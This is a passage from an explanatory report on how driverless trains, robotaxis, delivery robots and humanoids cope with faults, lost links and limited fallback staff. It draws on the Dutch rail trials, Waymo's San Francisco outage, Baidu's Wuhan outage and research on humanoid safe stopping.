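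German researchers have studied a tablet that a remote operator or an attendant on the train could use to drive to the next station if the automatic system failed. In the tests described in *Train driving by tablet* (2025), railway employees had an hour of online instruction, then drove once from the cab and once from the passenger area, where they could not see the track directly. The tablet could save an attendant from pushing through a crowded train to the front, and the controls would not depend on a mobile network if it connected directly to the train. The attendant would still need a reliable picture of the track ahead.

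### Whether remote driving saves staff time

Drivers who park trains spend much of their time getting to and from them. Albers and colleagues estimated how much staff time remote driving would save on four parking movements. In Utrecht and Lelystad, someone on site would still have to set the points by hand, and the estimates include that person's time.

The estimates for driving to or from a distant yard also add 15 minutes to each taxi trip for traffic and late taxis. The last column below leaves out this extra time.

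| Movement | Staff time now | With remote driving | Saving | Saving without the taxi allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede | 19.5 min | 12.0 min | 38% | 38% |
| Groningen | 45.9 min | 12.4 min | 73% | 60% |
| Utrecht | 26.4 min | 25.5 min | 3% | 3% |
| Lelystad | 45.4 min | 29.4 min | 35% | 3% |

The published average saving is 37.5%, but it falls to about 26% without the allowance. Nearly all of the saving in Lelystad comes from assuming that taxis are slow. Some allowance is reasonable, but a railway should measure its real waiting times before buying remote-driving equipment.

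These are estimates for single movements in which nothing goes wrong. They leave out the time to recover a stranded train, the extra breaks a screen-based job may require, and the possibility that remote drivers will drive more cautiously. The hours saved may also be scattered through the day in periods too short to reduce staff numbers. Albers and colleagues strongly advise against drawing firm conclusions from the figures.

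The trials used more people than ordinary driving because each remotely driven train had staff on board as well as a remote driver. A railway saves staff time only once it can run these trains without staff on board.

### Extra work for controllers

Automation can also create work in the control centre. Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues tested this in a Dutch simulation, described in the same *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* as the passenger survey. It involved 13 traffic controllers, who set routes and handle incidents, and six network controllers, who reroute and reschedule trains. Each team dealt with the same delays and disruptions twice, first with ordinary trains and then with GoA 2 trains. Every simulated train had a driver, so the simulation did not test remote driving.

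Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale:

| Situation | Role | Ordinary trains | GoA 2 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed trains | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delayed trains | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for delays but not for disruptions. The likely cause was a mismatch between the automatic trains and Dutch practice. Traffic controllers normally handle a small delay by changing when they set the train's route, without changing the timetable. The automatic trains followed the timetable, so network controllers had to change it.

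The study was small, some controllers did not know the area, and the simulator had faults. The order of the sessions probably made the increase look smaller, because participants found the scenarios easier the second time, although they may also have been more tired by then. Better software could remove much of the extra work. But a railway shouldn't assume that its existing control centre can look after automatic trains without more staff or new procedures.

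### Ore trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto already runs driverless trains in regular service outside a closed metro. They carry iron ore across the sparsely populated Pilbara region of Western Australia, and staff supervise them from Perth, more than 1,000 km away.

Onboard sensors can't easily protect level crossings from long, heavy trains, because the trains need so much distance to stop. A loaded ore train travelling at 70 km/h and slowing by 0.2 m/s² would need about 950 metres, which is 19 times the distance at which the Dutch cameras reliably detected a person. Protection at the crossing therefore has to keep vehicles off the track well before the train arrives. A detector there could warn the train of a stuck vehicle in time only if the warning came at least 49 seconds before the train was due at the crossing.

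Freight trains are also harder to drive remotely. Funke and colleagues explain that on European freight trains, the brake command travels slowly through an air pipe, and sudden changes in power can overload the couplings between wagons. A remote driver therefore has to plan further ahead than when driving a passenger train.

Staff in Perth can't walk to a failed train, so someone has to travel from a base nearer the line. A technician 150 km away by road would take almost two hours at 80 km/h. A metro could not leave passengers in a tunnel for that long, because they could get hot or decide to walk out. An ore train with nobody on board can wait, though the delay costs the company money and may block other trains.

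### What replaced the metro's safeguards

The Dutch trials show how much an open railway has to replace:

| Metro safeguard | Replacement in the Dutch trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track and platform doors | Cameras, low speeds in yards and stations, and a safety driver | The cameras' range is too short for main-line speeds |
| Signalling that tells the train how far it may go | Cameras that read the signals beside the track, with a person to correct them | The person may have only a second to react |
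| Trackside equipment that locates the train | Satellite positioning and a digital map | The map must match every change to the track |
| An attendant who can reach the train | A remote driver, with a safety driver on board | The remote driver needs a working link and a train that responds |
| A dependable voice link to the control centre | The train's ordinary radio, which the driver on board answers | The remote driver can't receive safety calls |

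Automatic braking needed the least change, because a train on an open line can also stop when its equipment or connection fails. Most of the other replacements depended on the safety driver, who could see further than the cameras, answer the radio and take over without a mobile network.

Funke and colleagues recommend introducing remote driving first in depots, then on empty main-line trains, and only later with passengers. It has already been tested at low speed on trams at a depot in Oslo. In a depot, a railway can control who is near the track and quickly send someone to a stopped vehicle, which restores two of the metro's safeguards without new technology.

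## Which features would hold for robots in open surroundings

A metro can manage with few fallback staff mainly because of seven features of how the railway is built and run. The Dutch trials showed how hard some of these are to replace, even on rails. The table gives a judgement of how far each feature would hold for robots. It has separate columns for humanoids in factories and in homes because the two settings differ so much.

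| Condition | Robotaxi | Pavement delivery robot | Wheeled warehouse robot | Humanoid in a factory | Humanoid in a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | Depends where | Mostly | Mostly | Only if it can balance | Only if it can balance, and people may be close |
| The surroundings are controlled | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The machine detects its own faults | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
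| A remote command cannot defeat basic protection | Partly | Unclear | Yes, with a separate safety stop | Unclear | Unclear |
| Someone can reach the machine quickly | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | Only the household |
| Faults rarely strike the whole fleet | No | Probably not | Partly | Partly | Probably not |
| One operator is responsible for machine, site and staff | No | No | Often | Often | No |

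The evidence is best for robotaxis, whose operators have to answer regulators' questions. Companies publish much less about how pavement robots fail, so the ratings for these robots rest mainly on their size, speed and surroundings.

### Stopping in a street

When a metro train stops in a tunnel, the signalling keeps other trains from hitting it. A car that stops in a traffic lane depends on the drivers behind it noticing in time, and it may block an ambulance.

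For automated vehicles, the standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal-risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish this from a safe state, because the best stop available may still carry more risk than people would accept. A stopped metro train is usually in a safe state as well, at least until the passengers get too hot.

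Whether a stopped robotaxi can wait for help depends on where it is. It can wait for hours in a parking space, but in the middle of a junction it may hold up a fire engine, even if it is unlikely to hit anyone. A metro train needs only working brakes to reach its safe state, but a car also needs to steer, see what is around it and find somewhere to stop.

Stopping safely is easier for a pavement robot. If it weighs 50 kg and travels at 6 km/h, it has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 2,800 times as much. The robot can stop almost at once, and anyone who walks into it will probably not be badly hurt. But it can block a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs, or stop halfway over a road crossing, which is why the table entry is "mostly".

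A wheeled warehouse robot stays upright without power and can usually wait where it is. But it must not stop in front of a fire exit, and if it holds a load above people's heads, it needs brakes that keep the load up when the power fails.

### When the connection drops at 50 km/h

NS's train braked to a standstill if the delay on its remote link passed two seconds. Many plans for remotely driven cars call for the same response. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested how this would affect the driver behind.

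They took drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. In each simulation, the vehicle in front loses its connection and brakes. The driver behind reacts after a set time, then brakes at up to 3.41 m/s², a rate between ordinary and emergency braking. The ranges below cover two models of that driver, one that brakes at the full rate and one that adjusts the braking to the gap.

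| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the pattern. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, that is 28 metres, and many drivers in towns follow much more closely. If the front car brakes half as hard, a gap of about seven metres is enough.

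Braking more gently is also risky, because from 50 km/h the front car would roll for 57 metres instead of 28 with nobody steering it. Automatic emergency braking doesn't solve this because it only reduces the harm from a crash that is about to happen, and lane-keeping systems don't because they need a driver to supervise them. Researchers in Munich propose that the remote driver always keep a "free corridor" ahead, long enough for the car to stop in. That protects whatever is in front of the car but not the driver behind it, and a pedestrian can still step into the corridor.

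These percentages are not crash rates, because every moment in the simulation had a car close behind, a single close follower could supply many of the moments, and the researchers didn't model how often connections fail. Brettin and colleagues wanted to show only that such crashes are plausible enough for a safety analysis to cover, and the results support that. A company that treats braking to a standstill as automatically safe is applying an assumption that comes from machines with nothing behind them.

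A robotaxi that drives itself can better handle losing its remote link, since it doesn't need the link to steer. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. But cars tend to ask for help where their own driving is least dependable.

### Permission to drive where the car can stop

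Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that gets help from a remote operator to drive through roadworks it can't handle. The connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer stop the car properly, and the automated system is already outside the conditions it was designed for, so nobody can predict what the car will do next. It might brake hard in front of a lorry or hit a construction worker.

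Operators currently choose where to allow remote operation mainly by the quality of the network. The paper proposes choosing instead by whether the vehicle could reach an adequate minimal-risk condition there without the remote operator, using a system built only for that purpose. A car with no acceptable way to stop inside roadworks would have to stay out of them, however strong the signal. The stopping system would also have to sense its surroundings, because a manoeuvre made without that information may end safely only by luck.

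This rule comes close to what metros already do, since their signalling never lets a train go beyond the point where it can safely stop. The rule would hamper robotaxis, because it excludes some of the places where remote help is most useful. Ole Hans, who co-wrote the paper, works for Vay, a remote-driving company that would benefit from not having to prove that a mobile network never fails. His affiliation doesn't weaken the argument much, because nobody can prove that.

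Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, say that a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, whereas a remote assistant can help only after it has stopped. They favour remote driving for roadworks and long stretches without lane markings, and assistance where the network is weak. Again, Vay sells remote driving. But if Hans and Walter are right about assistance, every request for it risks leaving a stationary car in the road.

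### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had robotaxis throughout the area. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this timeline in a filing of 30 January:

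| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, without notable trouble for the cars |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

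Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these were ordinary traffic delays. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted stops as cars, since there were only 829 cars, each stopping about twice on average. The two accounts agree better on how many cars staff or emergency crews had to move. The authority counts at least 63, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops.

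According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that officials at a city hearing on 2 March showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Emergency services also struggled to get through to Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

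The total work doesn't look impossible. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a minute of someone's time, 70 people could have handled them all in 100 minutes. Waymo had about that many on duty worldwide in February, although they also had to look after the rest of the fleet. The more likely problem is that requests came too close together or took longer than a minute each. Shared staff had the same weakness in the earlier queueing example.

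Some waiting robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noticed in pictures of the outage. Staff who answer one request at a time may free a car that is still blocked by the one in front, which they should have freed first. A metro controller at least has a screen that shows which train is blocking the rest.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the lights had started failing five hours before that. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need for rules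 on remote assistance.

An outage can disrupt the link to staff as well as overload them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stalled cars could get in the way after an earthquake or during a wildfire.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. At the March hearing, the company described better training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

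Marking a region should help more than hiring extra staff because it reduces the number of vehicles that need a person, as the automatic restart that SkyTrain lacked in 2014 would have done. It also makes every car in the region less cautious at once, so a mistake in the marking would affect all of them. Waymo would need to test the marking as carefully as any other change to the driving.

California has tightened its rules too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order fleets to keep out of an area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave and must give emergency crews access to a manual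 override. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* says the emergency provisions apply from 1 July 2026. These provisions directly address the problem of the blocked ambulance, as long as the cars can still receive the order and the roads are clear enough for them to leave.

### Faults that stop the whole fleet

The fault in San Francisco was outside the cars, but the one in Wuhan, in central China, seems to have been in the robotaxi system itself. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) reports that nobody was injured.

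Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). A car is easier to leave than a train, but that doesn't help much with fast traffic on one side and a drop on the other. China then suspended new licences for cars at this level of automation and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports.

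One fault can stop many trains on a metro, but a power cut in Singapore doesn't stop trains in Copenhagen. A robot company can send the same software to every city it serves, so one software fault could affect all of them. Pavement and household robots probably face the same risk if they depend on one company's servers. Warehouse robots get a better rating because an owner can run each site separately, and because a stopped robot with nobody on board can wait until staff are free to deal with it.

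### A humanoid needs power to stand still

Industrial robots usually have an emergency stop that cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then stays in place, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone or while carrying a heavy box.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory cell that deals with this by halting the robot in a standing position and leaving its power on so that it can balance. A watchdog timer triggers the same halt if regular messages stop arriving. A lost link therefore stops the robot, much as it makes a train brake. The halt doesn't protect against a dead battery or a failed leg motor, since the robot needs power and working leg motors to stay up.

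Existing certification standards apply to the equipment that detects a person and triggers the stop, but only partly to the stop itself. This is because no machinery standard governs how a legged robot comes to rest, and the standards for industrial robots assume that a machine is safe once it is passive.

Researchers are trying to work out when a humanoid robot can stop and stay standing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable posture. The robot has to stay inside this envelope at all times because someone could press the stop button at any moment. A train has a similar limit, but it is a distance along a track, while the robot's depends on its speed, every joint and how its feet touch the ground.

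*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) deals with a robot that may already be outside the envelope, for example in the middle of a run or with both feet off the ground. Trying to stop upright can then be worse than a controlled fall. The system estimates whether an upright stop would still work and chooses between stopping and falling. In a simulation of the Unitree G1 humanoid, it brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, taken from recorded human movements it had not trained on.

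That leaves about 6,500 states from which the stop failed. The system's false-positive rate was 3.89%, which seems to mean that it wrongly judged about one in 26 unstoppable states to be stoppable. Most warehouse work should be gentler than these movements, so a working robot might do better. But the simulation included no worn joints or oily floors.

A factory can tolerate some falls by keeping people out of the robot's toppling range, which moves its rating closer to that of a warehouse robot. A family can't keep that distance in a kitchen, where a controlled fall may be the best outcome for the robot and still injure a child beside it. On a staircase, the robot may have no stable way to stand.

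### Faults and bad advice

A metro's basic protection relies on conditions that equipment can measure, such as whether a door is closed and locked. A robotaxi can also detect a broken sensor or a flat tyre, but detecting that it has misread the street is much harder, and remote staff can miss that mistake too.

All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's office said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report contrasts this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

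The case shows why a metro's limits on its controllers are difficult to copy. A train has better evidence about its doors than a controller does, but a car requests advice when its own evidence is unclear, so it can't always use that evidence to reject the advice. It can still reject an instruction that would make it hit something directly in front of it, which is useful but protects against fewer mistakes than the metro's limits do.

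Most robotaxi companies limit the damage by restricting what remote staff can do. Waymo's assistants give advice and don't steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), close to the 18 km/h that Singapore proposes for trains without working protection.

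The speed limit also makes delays in the video less dangerous. Average one-way delays reported to the senator's office ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 250 milliseconds for staff overseas and 150 for staff in the United States. At 16 km/h, a car travels a little over a metre in 250 milliseconds.

In a warehouse, a scanner wired to the brakes can stop a wheeled robot regardless of what command arrives over the network. A humanoid might fall over if the scanner cut its power, so the protection has to work through the balance software. Humanoid makers have published little about how they keep a remote operator from overriding this protection, so the table says "unclear".

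### Who goes to the machine, and who is in charge

A robotaxi company could spread staff around a city the way Copenhagen spreads its stewards along the line, but on the worst days the staff would be stuck in traffic. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked the road.

Firefighters and police moved two of the cars. City officials said this wasn't their job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. A metro avoids this problem because one organisation usually controls the trains, the track and the staff who go out to them. A robotaxi company controls its cars and remote staff, while the city runs the traffic lights and a utility supplies the power. California's new rules partly make up for this split by giving the city some control over the fleet.

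Warehouses come closest to a metro because the owner can train the staff, mark out the floor and send someone to a stuck robot in a minute or two. The table entry is still "often" because the robot's maker, the software supplier and the warehouse may be separate companies, with nobody clearly responsible for the whole system, as in Yokohama.

A household robot has nobody in this role. The maker controls the software and a remote operator may control the arms, but the owner controls the stairs, the dog and the children. The owner is also the only person likely to be nearby, but may be out, asleep or too frail to lift the robot. Sacra's *NEO Targets Household Robotics Market* lists elderly care among the possible uses.

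### How many robots one person can help

| Machines | Published figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | About 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars each | The company |
| Restocking robots in Japanese shops | Up to 50 per operator | News report |
| Factory robots | 50 or more per supervisor | Industry article |
| Humanoid under full remote control | Three operators per robot over three shifts | Humanoid maker |

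The Waymo figure is for 17 February (Waymo, 2026). It also sets an upper limit on how often remote staff help, which every company refused to tell the senator's office. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides in that time, so they can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. The true figure must be lower, because nobody is busy all the time.

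The shops use a robot arm from the Tokyo company Telexistence to refill drinks coolers. According to Human Progress, staff at another company, Astro Robotics, monitor the robots day and night from Manila and put on a virtual-reality headset if one drops a can. RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) gives the ratio of 50 and a failure rate of about 4%.

If each robot moved 40 items an hour, those two numbers would mean 80 failures an hour across 50 robots, which gives the operator 45 seconds for each. That may be enough to deal with a dropped can. If it isn't, the robot can wait, because the worst result is a half-empty cooler. A high ratio of robots to operators is possible largely because nobody gets hurt when the operator is slow.

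An article in The Robot Report says one person can supervise 50 or more factory robots, though it presents this as a goal rather than a measurement. Humanoids are probably some way from it. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* reports that Foundation, which makes humanoids for factories, wants remote staff to step in only for unusual cases. The company thinks full remote control doesn't scale, since a robot working three shifts could need three operators. Covering weekends as well would bring that closer to the four and a half people a metro needs to staff one post around the clock.

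Some humanoids need more people than that in public demonstrations. At a robot race described in Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, two engineers steered one humanoid while two more held a frame to catch it if it fell. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, summarised in DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026), found that people often steer apparently autonomous humanoids in real time. A demonstration is therefore very weak evidence of how many staff a working fleet would need.

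Working fleets provide little evidence either. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO, but finds little public information on how often people had to intervene.

Household robots use remote staff differently. The humanoid maker 1X plans to deliver its first Neo robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The Robot Report explains that owners can book a remote operator to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know. Notebookcheck notes that 1X hadn't specified which tasks would need this at launch.

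Remote staff can fold laundry through a home robot at a booked time, but if the robot gets stuck in a doorway at night, someone needs to be on call. Both jobs require staff to see inside the home, whereas a metro's cameras show a public place.

### Building a metro around the robot

One solution is to keep robots in places that resemble a metro. 1X's older robot, EVE, has wheels and works best on flat, controlled routes, where operators watch its video and step in when necessary. A warehouse can go further and keep people out of the robots' area altogether. This works, and it explains the good ratings in the warehouse column.

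Confinement, however, removes much of the reason to build more ambitious robots. A robot that never has to climb stairs may not need legs. Specialised machines still outperform humanoids at high-volume work such as sorting parcels, according to the same article in The Robot Report. A robotaxi that needs a fenced road would be limited to fixed routes, like a small train.

Partial confinement looks more promising. Owners of 1X's Neo robot can set "no go" zones, which the company presents as a privacy feature but which could also keep the robot away from a staircase. The proposal to allow remote operation only where a car can reach a minimal-risk condition would similarly limit where remotely operated cars can drive, but neither restriction controls who enters the permitted area.

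Learned systems might handle exceptions that railway engineers never tried to automate. RATP had to work through Line 1's risks one by one, whereas robots increasingly learn from examples. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes models that combine seeing, planning and movement. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher on an ability that engineers would have had to program by hand three years earlier.

Events in San Francisco support this argument. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions with dark traffic lights, presumably many of them without help, and this is harder than most of the exceptions a metro train handles by itself. The backlog came from confirmation requests, a precaution that the company adopted in its early days and has since relaxed. Better driving could reduce the need for remote advice much further.

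Software could also take over when the link to people fails. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) imagine a port that loses contact with its remote staff as several ships approach. A system that can only pause would cause a queue, so they suggest that AI rearrange the dockings, mark its uncertain decisions and leave a log for the staff to review. They haven't tested this, and a port has the advantage that ships can wait offshore.

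Physical problems will probably last longer. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that robots that work like humans will have to "master physics", meaning the forces involved in touching and handling objects. A robot that detects that it has fallen behind a sofa may still need someone to pick it up.
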